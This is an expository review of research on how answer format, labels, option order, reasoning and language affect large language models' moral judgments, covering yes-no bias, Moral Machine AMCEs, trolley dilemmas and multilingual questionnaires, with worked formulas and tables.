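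Huang (2026) designed such a test in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* to explain the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues had found in chat-tuned models. The latest version of the study, retitled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, is much larger than the first and reaches different conclusions. It uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, and ten tuned frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang ran the models with different amounts of reasoning, making 23 configurations, and collected 1.35 million answers in the summer of 2026.

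### Reversing one factor at a time

Each dilemma sets a moral rule against a greater good. Huang asks whether the model approves of the rule-breaking action, then replaces "approve" with "oppose" and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. A model that supports the action should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Let $p_+$ be the probability that it supports the action when support takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when support takes a "no". Its stance $z$ and its bias $b$ are

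$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance runs from −1 (always rejects the action) to +1 (always supports it), and the bias from −1 (always answers "no") to +1 (always answers "yes").

Suppose $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.3$. Then $z = 0.9 + 0.3 - 1 = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. The model slightly favors the action, supporting it in 60 percent of answers on average, but it leans heavily toward "yes". It answers "yes" to 90 percent of the questions that ask whether it approves and to 70 percent of those that ask whether it opposes. A researcher would report strong support after asking only the first kind of question and majority opposition after asking only the second.

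This $b$ still mixes the word with its position, so Huang also prints the options in both orders. If $w$ is the pull of the word and $o$ the pull of the position, then

$$b_{\text{yes first}} = w + o, \qquad b_{\text{no first}} = w - o.$$

The word effect $w$ is therefore the average of the two biases, and the position effect $o$ is half the difference between them. A negative $w$ shifts answers toward "no", and a negative $o$ shifts them toward the last option.

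Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning has a bias of −0.91 when "yes" is printed before "no", the usual order. The words themselves account for −0.70 of this and their order for −0.21. If "no" were printed first, the bias would be only about −0.48 by the same calculation. On pairs of opposite questions modelled on those of Cheung and colleagues, the model answered "no" to both 94 percent of the time when "yes" came first and 79 percent when "no" came first.

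In these prompts "no" is always the negative answer, so a preference for the word can't be distinguished from a preference for the verdict. Huang separates the two by replacing the words with letters. "A" means yes and "B" means no in half of the prompts, and the meanings are reversed in the other half. Using every combination of verb, letter meaning and answer order gives eight versions of each question. The verdict effect is the model's preference for the affirmative answer across all eight. Any preference for a letter or a position cancels out. The model's judgment of the action also cancels out, because the affirmative answer supports the action in half of the versions and condemns it in the other half.

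### Different models, different biases

These results are for three models without extended reasoning. The first three columns of figures come from prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answer options, and the last from prompts with letters as the options. "One verb" means only "approve" changed to "oppose". "Whole question" means Huang asked about the opposite course of action, for example whether to keep the money instead of whether to give it away.

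| Model | What changed | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One verb | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whole question | −0.96 | −0.85 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One verb | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whole question | −0.94 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | One verb | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
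| GPT-5.6-Luna | Whole question | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

On the one-verb questions, Sonnet 4.5 and Luna have almost opposite problems. Sonnet tends to answer "no" because of the word and its position, and the verdict effect nearly disappears when letters replace the words. With letters, however, Sonnet leans toward "B" by about 0.40. This estimate uses only 11 dilemmas because many of Sonnet's answers were unusable.

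Luna looks almost unbiased when it answers "yes" or "no". With letters, though, it gives the affirmative answer about 71 percent of the time, where a consistent model would give it half the time. The effect was almost as large with numerals (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). This may be because Luna has a bias toward affirming and an equally strong bias toward the word "no", which cancel when it answers in words. That explanation assumes the bias toward affirming is as strong with words as with letters, which Huang's design can't test directly.

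Luna's result also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. When Huang changed the whole question, the verdict effect shrank to +0.13 with letters and +0.07 with numerals, and both intervals included zero. Luna instead leaned toward answering "no". Huang therefore limits the claim about Luna's verdict effect to the one-verb questions.

Answering "no" twice could be reasonable, since a person who is torn about assisted suicide may neither approve of it nor oppose it. Huang grants that yes-or-no answers can't fully exclude this explanation, but offers some evidence against it. When the models could answer in their own words, two judge models agreed on which action the answer chose in 97.5 percent of cases, so real indecision was rare. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet the word effect was −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.03 for GPT-5.4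 mini. If ambivalence caused the double "no", both models should have shown it.

The results from the larger set of models don't support the first version's conclusion that frontier models are biased toward words and positions but not verdicts. That version of the study tested seven configurations with letters and found a verdict effect close to zero in all of them. In the larger set, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini with low reasoning both had verdict effects of about +0.32, while the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning had no effect of any kind above 0.06. A correction that works for one model can therefore be useless or harmful for another.

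Reasoning helps some models more than others. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's extra pull toward real "yes" and "no" words, compared with arbitrary labels, fell from 0.37 to about zero. Luna's verdict effect fell from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.23 at the high one. GPT-5.4 mini's effect first rose from +0.22 to +0.32, then dropped to +0.12.

### Opinions that survive a change of format

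Despite these biases, the models seem to have moral opinions stable enough to measure. Huang also had them rate how acceptable each action and its alternative were, using two number scales, three wordings and both directions of the scale. Combining the ratings gives a stance $\theta$ between −1 and +1. Equivalent forms of the question moved $\theta$ by only 0.10 to 0.21 on average, while stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points in every configuration.

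Across the 21 configurations with free-text data, the typical correlation between the free-text answers and the ratings was 0.87, and the yes-or-no stance $z$ agreed with the free text equally well. This is good evidence that a model's ranking of the dilemmas doesn't depend on the format. It is weaker evidence about how strongly a model supports breaking rules overall, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation.

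Some differences in opinion between models are clearly real. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash gave the rule-breaking action a score of +0.99, while all 22 other configurations gave it a negative score. Gemini 3 Flash rated the action acceptable whether high or low numbers meant acceptable, and it also chose that action in free text.

Huang combines the ratings and the forced answers in one formula, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function:

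$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the pull of the format, in the same units as the stance, and $s$ measures how gradually the answer changes with the stance, so a decisive model has a small $s$. For Haiku 4.5's word effect, the estimates are $m = -0.42$ and $s = 0.38$. The bias is about −0.50 on a dilemma where the model is undecided ($\theta = 0$), and less than half as large where it firmly supports the action ($\theta = 0.8$). So a researcher who picks dilemmas on which a model has firm views will find little bias, even if the model is sensitive to wording.

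Huang tested the formula by predicting Haiku's average biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at the forced answers. The formula predicted a word effect of −0.44 and a position effect of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. But its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and Haiku's old average would have been a better guess for position than the formula.

### "Case 1" or "(A)"

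Answer labels can also change verdicts in trolley-style dilemmas, where the options are not "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama-2-7B-chat's preferences almost entirely reversed, and nearly all its valid answers were "(B)".

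A model that always gives the same label should show no preferences in a balanced experiment, but this experiment was unbalanced. In the comparisons between old and young people, choosing "Case 1" meant saving the old in 6,385 dilemmas and the young in 2,071. A model that always chose "Case 1" would have appeared to prefer saving the old in about three out of four dilemmas, even though it ignored age.

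Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each kind of person was equally likely to appear under either label. They then tried 16 versions of the prompt on four tuned models, varying the labels, the order, the punctuation and small details of wording:

| Tuned model | Verdicts that changed when "(A)/(B)" replaced "Case 1/2" | Same verdict in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 0% |
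| Mistral-7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 1.28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 12.61% |

Mistral's results show why the effects of label and position should be tested separately. Only 10 percent of its verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the labels and left the two scenarios in place, but 78 percent changed when they swapped the scenarios and left the labels in place. A preference for one position fits these results better than the preference for one label that Oh and Demberg propose, because a model that followed the label would also have changed its verdict when the labels were swapped.

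The researchers conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in such dilemmas. That seems too strong for Llama-3.1-70B. A model answering at random would give the same verdict in all 16 versions only about 0.003 percent of the time, so 12.61 percent is far from random. The researchers also tested dilemmas that differed in a single attribute, and counted a verdict as unstable if it differed across three versions of the prompt. Random verdicts would be unstable 75 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-70B was unstable on 70 percent of the dilemmas about gender, but on only 16 percent of those between humans and pets and 22 percent of those about the number of lives. It seems to have real preferences about species and the number of lives, and close to none about gender.

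One OLMo model, tested at two stages of training, chose "Case 2" in 99 percent of the balanced dilemmas after supervised fine-tuning and in 96 percent after DPO. It showed little preference on most attributes at either stage. In the original, unbalanced scenarios, such a strong bias toward one label would have looked like a set of moral preferences, and a researcher comparing the stages could have mistaken a small change in that bias for a change in values. Oh and Demberg did not report the pretrained model's answers, so these results can't show whether the bias began with fine-tuning.

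### A recount of "no" answers

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the content, a tendency known as acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests five tuned models for this tendency on classification tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. It compares a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", with questions about whether the model agrees or disagrees that a clause is valid. It reports that in English the models lean toward answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and that there is no clear pattern in German or Polish.

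The published counts don't support this conclusion well. For the questions about disagreement, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model had picked the opposite option in the neutral question. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times, which Braun treats as a large rise from 479. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the option the model had picked 2,915 times, so "no" actually became less common.

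It is simpler to put the two opposite questions together, as Huang does. A consistent model answers "no" to exactly one of them, so "no" should make up half of its answers. The shares for the 3,394 English items, calculated from the study's counts, are:

| Tuned model | "No" when asked if it agrees | "No" when asked if it disagrees | "No" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
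| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

On this count, four of the five models lean toward "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. However, the models in the study chose the negative option more often when a question about agreement replaced the neutral choice. That could be a pull toward "no", but it could equally come from the neutral prompt, which always listed the positive option first. The study is therefore weak support for a general pull toward "no", and it didn't involve moral questions.

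### Consistent answers that are easier to sway

One remedy is to train models until the answer format no longer changes their verdicts, but a model can be consistent without judging well. A model that always sides with whoever is telling the story will give the same verdict in every format, so its bias $b$ is zero even though its judgment is worthless. Consistency tests measure only whether equivalent questions get the same answer, so they can't establish validity, which requires that the answer reflect sound moral judgment.

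*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) shows the two diverging during training. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical viewpoint, then picked the better one in each pair it compared. Reinforcement learning rewarded the winning arguments.

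In the paper, "Base" means Google's Gemma-4 E4B before this training, but that model was already instruction-tuned. The comparison therefore shows the effect of extra training on a tuned model, not the effect of turning a pretrained model into an assistant.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
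| Indirect or hedged replies to people seeking advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Siding with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct morals for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise, which is the one in the prompt. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt had a similar but stronger effect. Order-dependent verdicts fell to 2.1 percent, and acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29 percent.

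The changes in validity are small, and the measures are imperfect because a user's framing is sometimes correct and people can reasonably draw more than one moral from a fable. The researchers also trained only one model size, with one run for each version of the method. Still, order-dependence halved with no sign of better judgment, and only on one kind of task. When the trained model compared other people's arguments, its preference depended on their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training.

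### What this does to claims about tuning

Suppose a researcher asks a base model and its tuned version whether they approve of an action, and the share of "yes" answers rises from 60 to 90 percent. It would be natural to conclude that tuning made the model more favourable to the action. Rearranging the formulas for $z$ and $b$ gives $p_+ = (1 + z + b)/2$, so the change in the answers is

$$\Delta p_+ = \frac{\Delta z + \Delta b}{2}.$$

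The 30-point rise could come from the stance, the bias, or both. If the base model has $p_+ = p_- = 0.6$ and the tuned model has the earlier values of 0.9 and 0.3, then $z$ is 0.2 for both, so tuning has left the stance unchanged and added a strong bias toward "yes". If the same two models were asked whether they oppose the action, tuning would seem to have turned the model against it.

Tuning that only sharpens a model's answers can appear to create a much larger format bias. If the format pull is $m = -0.42$ and the model is undecided on a dilemma, the bias is −0.07 with $s = 3$, which gives the flat probabilities typical of many base models. With $s = 0.38$, the same pull gives a bias of −0.50, about seven times as large.

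These results are good reason to doubt any claim about values that rests on one answer format. They don't refute the claim that tuning changes values, or even the narrower claim that it creates a yes-no bias, because none of the studies here tested a model that had only been pretrained. Even if the bias is toward particular words or answer positions, chat tuning may still have caused it. The tuned models' stable opinions could also have come from either pretraining or tuning.

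A matched-pair test could settle much of this. Researchers would give a base model and the model tuned from it the same dilemmas in all the crossed versions, with words and with letters, and would reverse the questions both by changing the verb and by changing the whole question. They would collect ratings as well, and keep the earlier safeguards on obvious cases and chat templates. The main outcomes would be fairly easy to tell apart:

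| Result in the matched pair | What tuning probably changed |
|---|---|
| The stance moves in the same direction with words, letters and ratings | The model's moral position |
| The stance stays put, but the pull $m$ of a word, position or verdict grows | Its response to the format |
| The stance and $m$ stay put, but $s$ falls | How decisively it answers |

More than one of these could happen at once, and the answer may differ between model families as much as it did between Sonnet 4.5 and Luna.

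## Trolley dilemmas and moral questionnaires across languages and cultures

Trolley dilemmas are useful for comparing models' moral answers across languages because they are short enough to translate and millions of people in many countries have answered them. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original trolley problem in 1967. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later discussed a footbridge version, in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the man, even though the death toll is the same.

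### The Moral Machine and how to read an AMCE

The Moral Machine is a website that replaces the trolley with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must kill one of two groups, and visitors choose which. The dilemmas vary nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether the people are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. The data cover 39.61 million choices by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). Visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries especially well.

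Researchers summarize the choices with average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE measures how much one attribute changes a group's chance of survival. For age it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{young}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}, x) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}, x)\big],$$

where $x$ stands for all the other attributes and the average runs over the combinations in the experiment. Values run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means a preference for the opposite attribute, as *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains.

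Suppose that every dilemma sets a young person against an old one, and that the only other thing that varies is which of them the car must swerve to spare. A model spares each person with these invented probabilities:

| Person | Car spares them by staying on course | Car spares them by swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Old | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Being young raises the chance of survival by 0.50 in both columns, so the AMCE for youth is 0.50. Staying on course raises it by 0.10 in both rows, so the AMCE for inaction is 0.10. In head-to-head dilemmas like these, the AMCE for youth equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of dilemmas in which the young person survives, which is 0.75 here.

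The worldwide AMCE for sparing the young is 0.49, so people choose the young over the old about 75 percent of the time. Among the 130 countries with enough data, respondents in Japan have the weakest preference for saving the larger group. Their AMCE is 0.374, so they still save the larger group about 69 percent of the time.

With these data, researchers can ask three things about a model:

- Do its preferences match people's on average?
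- Do they change with the language of the prompt?
- Do those changes follow the culture of the people who speak the language?

A model's answers can vary by language without matching the differences between the people who speak those languages. For example, if French people favour the young more strongly than Japanese people do, a model that favours the young more in Japanese than in French varies in the opposite direction.

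### Fifty-two models in English

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) compared the average preferences of 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma, with those of humans. They gave the models Moral Machine dilemmas and measured the Euclidean distance between each model's nine AMCEs and the human ones. They describe their sample as including both base models and models tuned for dialogue, but they did not compare any base model with its own tuned version.

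GPT-4 came closest to people, with a distance of 0.6 for its January 2024 version. Its preferences mostly went in the same direction as people's but were much stronger. Its AMCEs for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 in people. In head-to-head dilemmas, this means GPT-4 would spare the humans at least 95 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for people.

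Larger open models tended to be closer to people (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54). The 70B Llama models were 0.7 to 0.8 away, and most of the smaller ones were 1.1 to 1.6 away. There were large exceptions. Llama 3 8B was 0.8 away, while its successor at the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, was 1.6 away.

A model that chose at random would have AMCEs of zero, putting it at a distance of about 1.1 from the human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto quote. The median open model, at 1.2, was therefore slightly further from people than random choice would be. The effect of size may arise partly because larger models understand the dilemmas better or depend less on the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", which alone can create apparent preferences.

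Product updates sometimes reversed or removed a preference. Earlier versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians (AMCE of −0.7), and the next version favoured pedestrians (+0.7). GPT-3.5's preference for people who cross legally fell from 0.7 in March 2023 to about zero in later versions. Developers can update a product by changing only its post-training, so tuning may have caused these shifts, but outsiders can't check whether the pretrained weights also changed.

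### Trolley verdicts of reasoning models

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to both the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, where the utilitarian answer is to sacrifice one person to save five. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with the same version of GPT-4o, three other OpenAI models and several prompts. The original prompt only named the dilemma ("You know the Trolley Problem") and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Another prompt described the scenario in full. The table gives the percentage of utilitarian answers:

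| Tuned model | Trained to reason | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | Yes | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

On the trolley problem, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared either when the prompt described the scenario or when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. GPT-4o's low score on the original prompt came mostly from refusals and evasive replies, which made up 69 percent of its answers. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning makes the verdict more robust to wording rather than more utilitarian.

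The footbridge results are better evidence that reasoning models differ. Given the full description, both reasoning models endorsed pushing the man fairly often, while the other two never did. But GPT-4o-mini endorsed it 92 percent of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible, so even this difference depends on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's answers are also somewhat suspect, because it answered "yes" to a trolley prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

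The share of utilitarian answers GPT-4o gave to the original trolley prompt also fell from 30 percent on March 5, 2026 to 14 percent nine days later, although OpenAI's interface showed the same model version. Himmelreich suspects that a change in the safety filters outside the model caused the drop. A researcher comparing a base model with a tuned one through a company's servers could easily mistake such a change for an effect of training.

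All four models are tuned, and OpenAI's reasoning and non-reasoning models may differ in many ways besides reasoning training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) make a cleaner comparison by turning thinking on and off in the same model. In the first study, all five frontier models judged it permissible to divert the trolley. This method measures what reasoning does while the model answers, but it can't show what reasoning training did to the weights, because the model uses the same weights in both modes.

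No published study appears to have given the Moral Machine or footbridge dilemmas to both a base model and the model tuned from it. Oh and Demberg's comparison of OLMo checkpoints came close, but its earliest checkpoint had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) built MultiTP, a dataset for testing models outside English. They wrote 460 Moral Machine vignettes, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the two groups in each vignette in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. All 19 models they tested were tuned, including the one they call GPT-3, which is text-davinci-003 and had RLHF.

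The prompt began the model's answer ("it should save...") to discourage refusals. It listed the groups as bullet points to avoid labels like "Case 1" and the word "swerving", which affected the models' responses. In 18 of the 19 models, at least 94 percent of choices stayed the same when the order of the groups changed.

A model's profile $p_m$ is six percentages, one for each of species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Its misalignment is the distance from the human profile $p_h$,

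$$\text{MIS} = \lVert p_h - p_m \rVert_2,$$

which can range from 0 to $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. Jin and colleagues averaged the scores for the individual languages, giving more weight to languages with more speakers. Llama 3.1 70B did best, at 0.55, and GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 1.45. GPT-4o-mini's preferences were close to all-or-nothing. It spared humans over animals every time, for example.

The next table compares Llama 3.1 70B's choices, averaged over languages, with people's choices. The human percentages are approximate, converted from the rounded AMCEs that bin Ahmad and Takemoto quote.

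| Preference | People (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80 | 87 |
| More lives over fewer | 80 | 80 |
| Young over old | 75 | 76 |
| Higher status over lower | 65 | 66 |
| Fit over less fit | 60 | 70 |
| Women over men | 55 | 85 |

On average, the best model differed from people mainly in how often it saved women. Across all 19 models, gender was also the preference that correlated most strongly with misalignment, with a correlation of 0.87.

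The distance between these two columns is only about 0.32, though, compared with the reported 0.55. The reported score averages the distances measured in each language, so if a preference is too strong in Thai and too weak in Dutch, both errors raise the score, whereas in the table they cancel. A low score therefore requires the right preferences in each language.

Here too, a model that spared each group half the time in every language would score well. It would be about 0.53 away from the human column, slightly closer than the best of the 19 models. If researchers added base models to MultiTP, one that guessed at random could therefore rank as the best aligned, and tuning would seem to have moved it away from human values.

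In their best-known result, Jin and colleagues found no strong evidence of inequality between languages. They expected models to match people better in widely spoken languages, but the correlation between a language's misalignment and its number of speakers was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every model, and never significant. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. However, a model could still get an unremarkable score in a language it barely understands, because guessing raises misalignment so little. The number of speakers also only roughly tracks the amount of training text. Icelandic, for instance, has far fewer speakers than Hausa but a large body of writing online.

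Every model's preferences varied with the language. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups based on Llama 3.1 70B's answers, and the groups do not look like cultural ones. Dutch is grouped with Tamil, Yoruba and Hawaiian, German with Bengali and Swahili, and English with Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Finnish.

MultiTP doesn't directly test whether the variation follows cultural differences. A language's misalignment score reflects both a model's general mismatch with people and its failure to adjust to speakers of that language. Matching languages to countries is also difficult because one set of English answers has to represent Australia, Nigeria and the United States.

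When Jin and colleagues suppressed the refusal behaviour of four of the open models, the models' answers moved closer to people's. Developers teach refusal in post-training, so post-training may cause some of the mismatch between the models' answers and people's. The tuned models had tended most to avoid choosing on sensitive subjects such as gender, where the mismatch was greatest.

### Does the variation follow culture?

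In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) tested the cultural question more directly but on a smaller scale. They used 6,500 dilemmas from the Moral Machine's generator and the website's own translations in ten languages, which avoids machine translation of the scenarios. All 12 models were tuned. The researchers had to drop five, including all three Llama 2 models, which refused every prompt. Three of the remaining seven chose at random.

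Awad and colleagues had found that countries fall into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters with different preferences. None of the models reproduced these clusters. Vida and colleagues conclude that the models have moral preferences that change with the language, but not in the same way as the preferences of the people who speak it.

The mapping from language to culture was crude. The researchers assigned each language to the cluster that contains most of the countries where it is official, so Portuguese counts as Western because of Angola, Brazil and Portugal, and Spanish is the only Southern language. The share of unusable sessions ranged from 1 percent in English to 38 percent in Arabic, so some differences between languages could reflect which models and dilemmas remained.

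In all three clusters, Llama 3 70B preferred to save fewer people rather than more, and pets rather than humans. In MultiTP, the same model saved the larger group 83 percent of the time and humans 94 percent of the time. It may have misread the task. Vida and colleagues told it to choose one of two scenarios, each describing who will die. If it answered with the number of the group to save instead, all its preferences would appear reversed.

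The error scores fit the misreading explanation fairly well. The three random models had an error of about 0.33 against the human AMCEs, and an exact mirror image of human preferences would have twice that, about 0.66. Llama 3 70B's error was 0.67. Its preferences weren't an exact mirror image, because it showed little preference about age or fitness, but misreading is more plausible than a stable preference for killing as many people as possible.

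### Moral questionnaires in eight languages

Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, and the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-NeMo 12B, all tuned. Each model answered 100 times in each of eight languages, using the questionnaire's official translations. The scores differed significantly between languages on every foundation. These are the averages for four Western languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and four others (Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese), on the 1 to 5 scale:

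| Tuned model | Care, Western | Care, other | Purity, Western | Purity, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.70 | 4.07 | 3.37 | 3.06 |
| Mistral-NeMo | 3.97 | 3.13 | 2.84 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.04 | 3.59 | 2.79 | 2.60 |

All four models emphasized purity more in Western languages. People mostly show the opposite pattern in Atari and colleagues' data, although Japan is an exception and national averages for purity are hard to compare. Still, this is some evidence that the models' variation across languages doesn't follow culture.

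Weaker command of a language could explain part of the difference. Mistral-NeMo's six scores range from 2.66 to 3.97 in the Western languages and from 2.40 to 3.13 in the others, and random answers would average 3. But its equality score is further from 3 in the other languages, so guessing isn't the whole explanation.

Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language and do not impose English norms on the others. One reason Aksoy gives is that most differences between English and other individual languages were not significant. But we would also expect small differences from English if English norms had spread to the other languages. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether a model's answers in Arabic are closer to those of Arabic speakers than to those of English speakers.

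### Judgments by native speakers

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The 2026 rewrite, discussed here, covers 13 open models with 2B to 70B parameters. It doesn't label them "base" or "instruct", but they were most likely tuned, because they had to follow detailed instructions and return structured answers.

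Part of the test used dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged independently, so translation can't explain the differences between languages. The models agreed most with the English speakers. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false positives and missed cases, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

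Moral outlook alone can't explain such a low Hindi score. If the majority chooses each of the two actions about half the time, random choices would score 0.5, and a model that always picked the same action would score 0.33. The models probably kept giving one answer in Hindi, or gave many unusable ones. So even without translation, the models still have trouble following the instructions in some languages.

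The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used another model to classify Qwen3.5-27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was most common. The moral values of the human annotators had little consistent relation to the models' choices.

In 2022, Hämmerl and colleagues found a similar mismatch with culture in an older model, XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in many languages. An encoder learns to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, so XLM-R is neither a base model nor a tuned model in the usual sense. To get usable results, they trained it further to represent whole sentences, then measured where phrases fell on a scale from bad to good. The differences between languages did not match the differences between people in the corresponding countries.

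Some of those differences were mistakes. The model rated the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") as good, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word. If a study reported only average scores, readers could mistake an error like this for a German moral attitude.

### Does tuning flatten cultural variation?

Critics of post-training suspect that it replaces the moral variety of the pretraining text with one global assistant morality. The idea is plausible, since a developer typically trains one assistant persona for all its users, and the example answers and ratings may come from a narrow group of people. To test it, let $d_\ell$ be the difference between a model's profile in language $\ell$ and its average profile over all $N$ languages. The spread is

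$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\ell \lVert d_\ell \rVert^2.$$

Tuning flattens variation if $V$ is lower in the tuned model than in its base model. Whether that variation is *cultural* depends on how well each $d_\ell$ matches the corresponding difference between speakers of that language and people in general. Erratic answers also add to $V$, so a base model that reads Lao badly could appear more culturally varied than its tuned version.

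A change in confidence can also imitate flattening. Here are two invented preferences in two languages, before and after tuning that only sharpens the probabilities (it multiplies the log-odds by 5):

| Preference | Base model | Gap (points) | Tuned model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 70% and 80% | 10 | 98.6% and 99.9% | 1.3 |
| Women over men | 45% and 55% | 10 | 27% and 73% | 46 |

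The strong preference becomes nearly universal, as with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini on species, while the weak one makes the two languages seem to reflect opposing cultures. In both cases, tuning has neither added nor removed cultural knowledge.

Nobody appears to have measured $V$ in a matched pair. The available results for tuned models don't look very uniform across languages. Jin and colleagues report a standard deviation across languages of 14.7 to 24.7 points. If that figure covers all six preferences together, it comes to roughly 6 to 10 points for each. Among people, Japan is the most extreme country on saving the larger group, at about 11 points below the average. Tuned models thus seem to vary between languages about as much as people vary between countries. The more obvious problem is that the models' variation goes in the wrong directions, and tuning may not be the cause.

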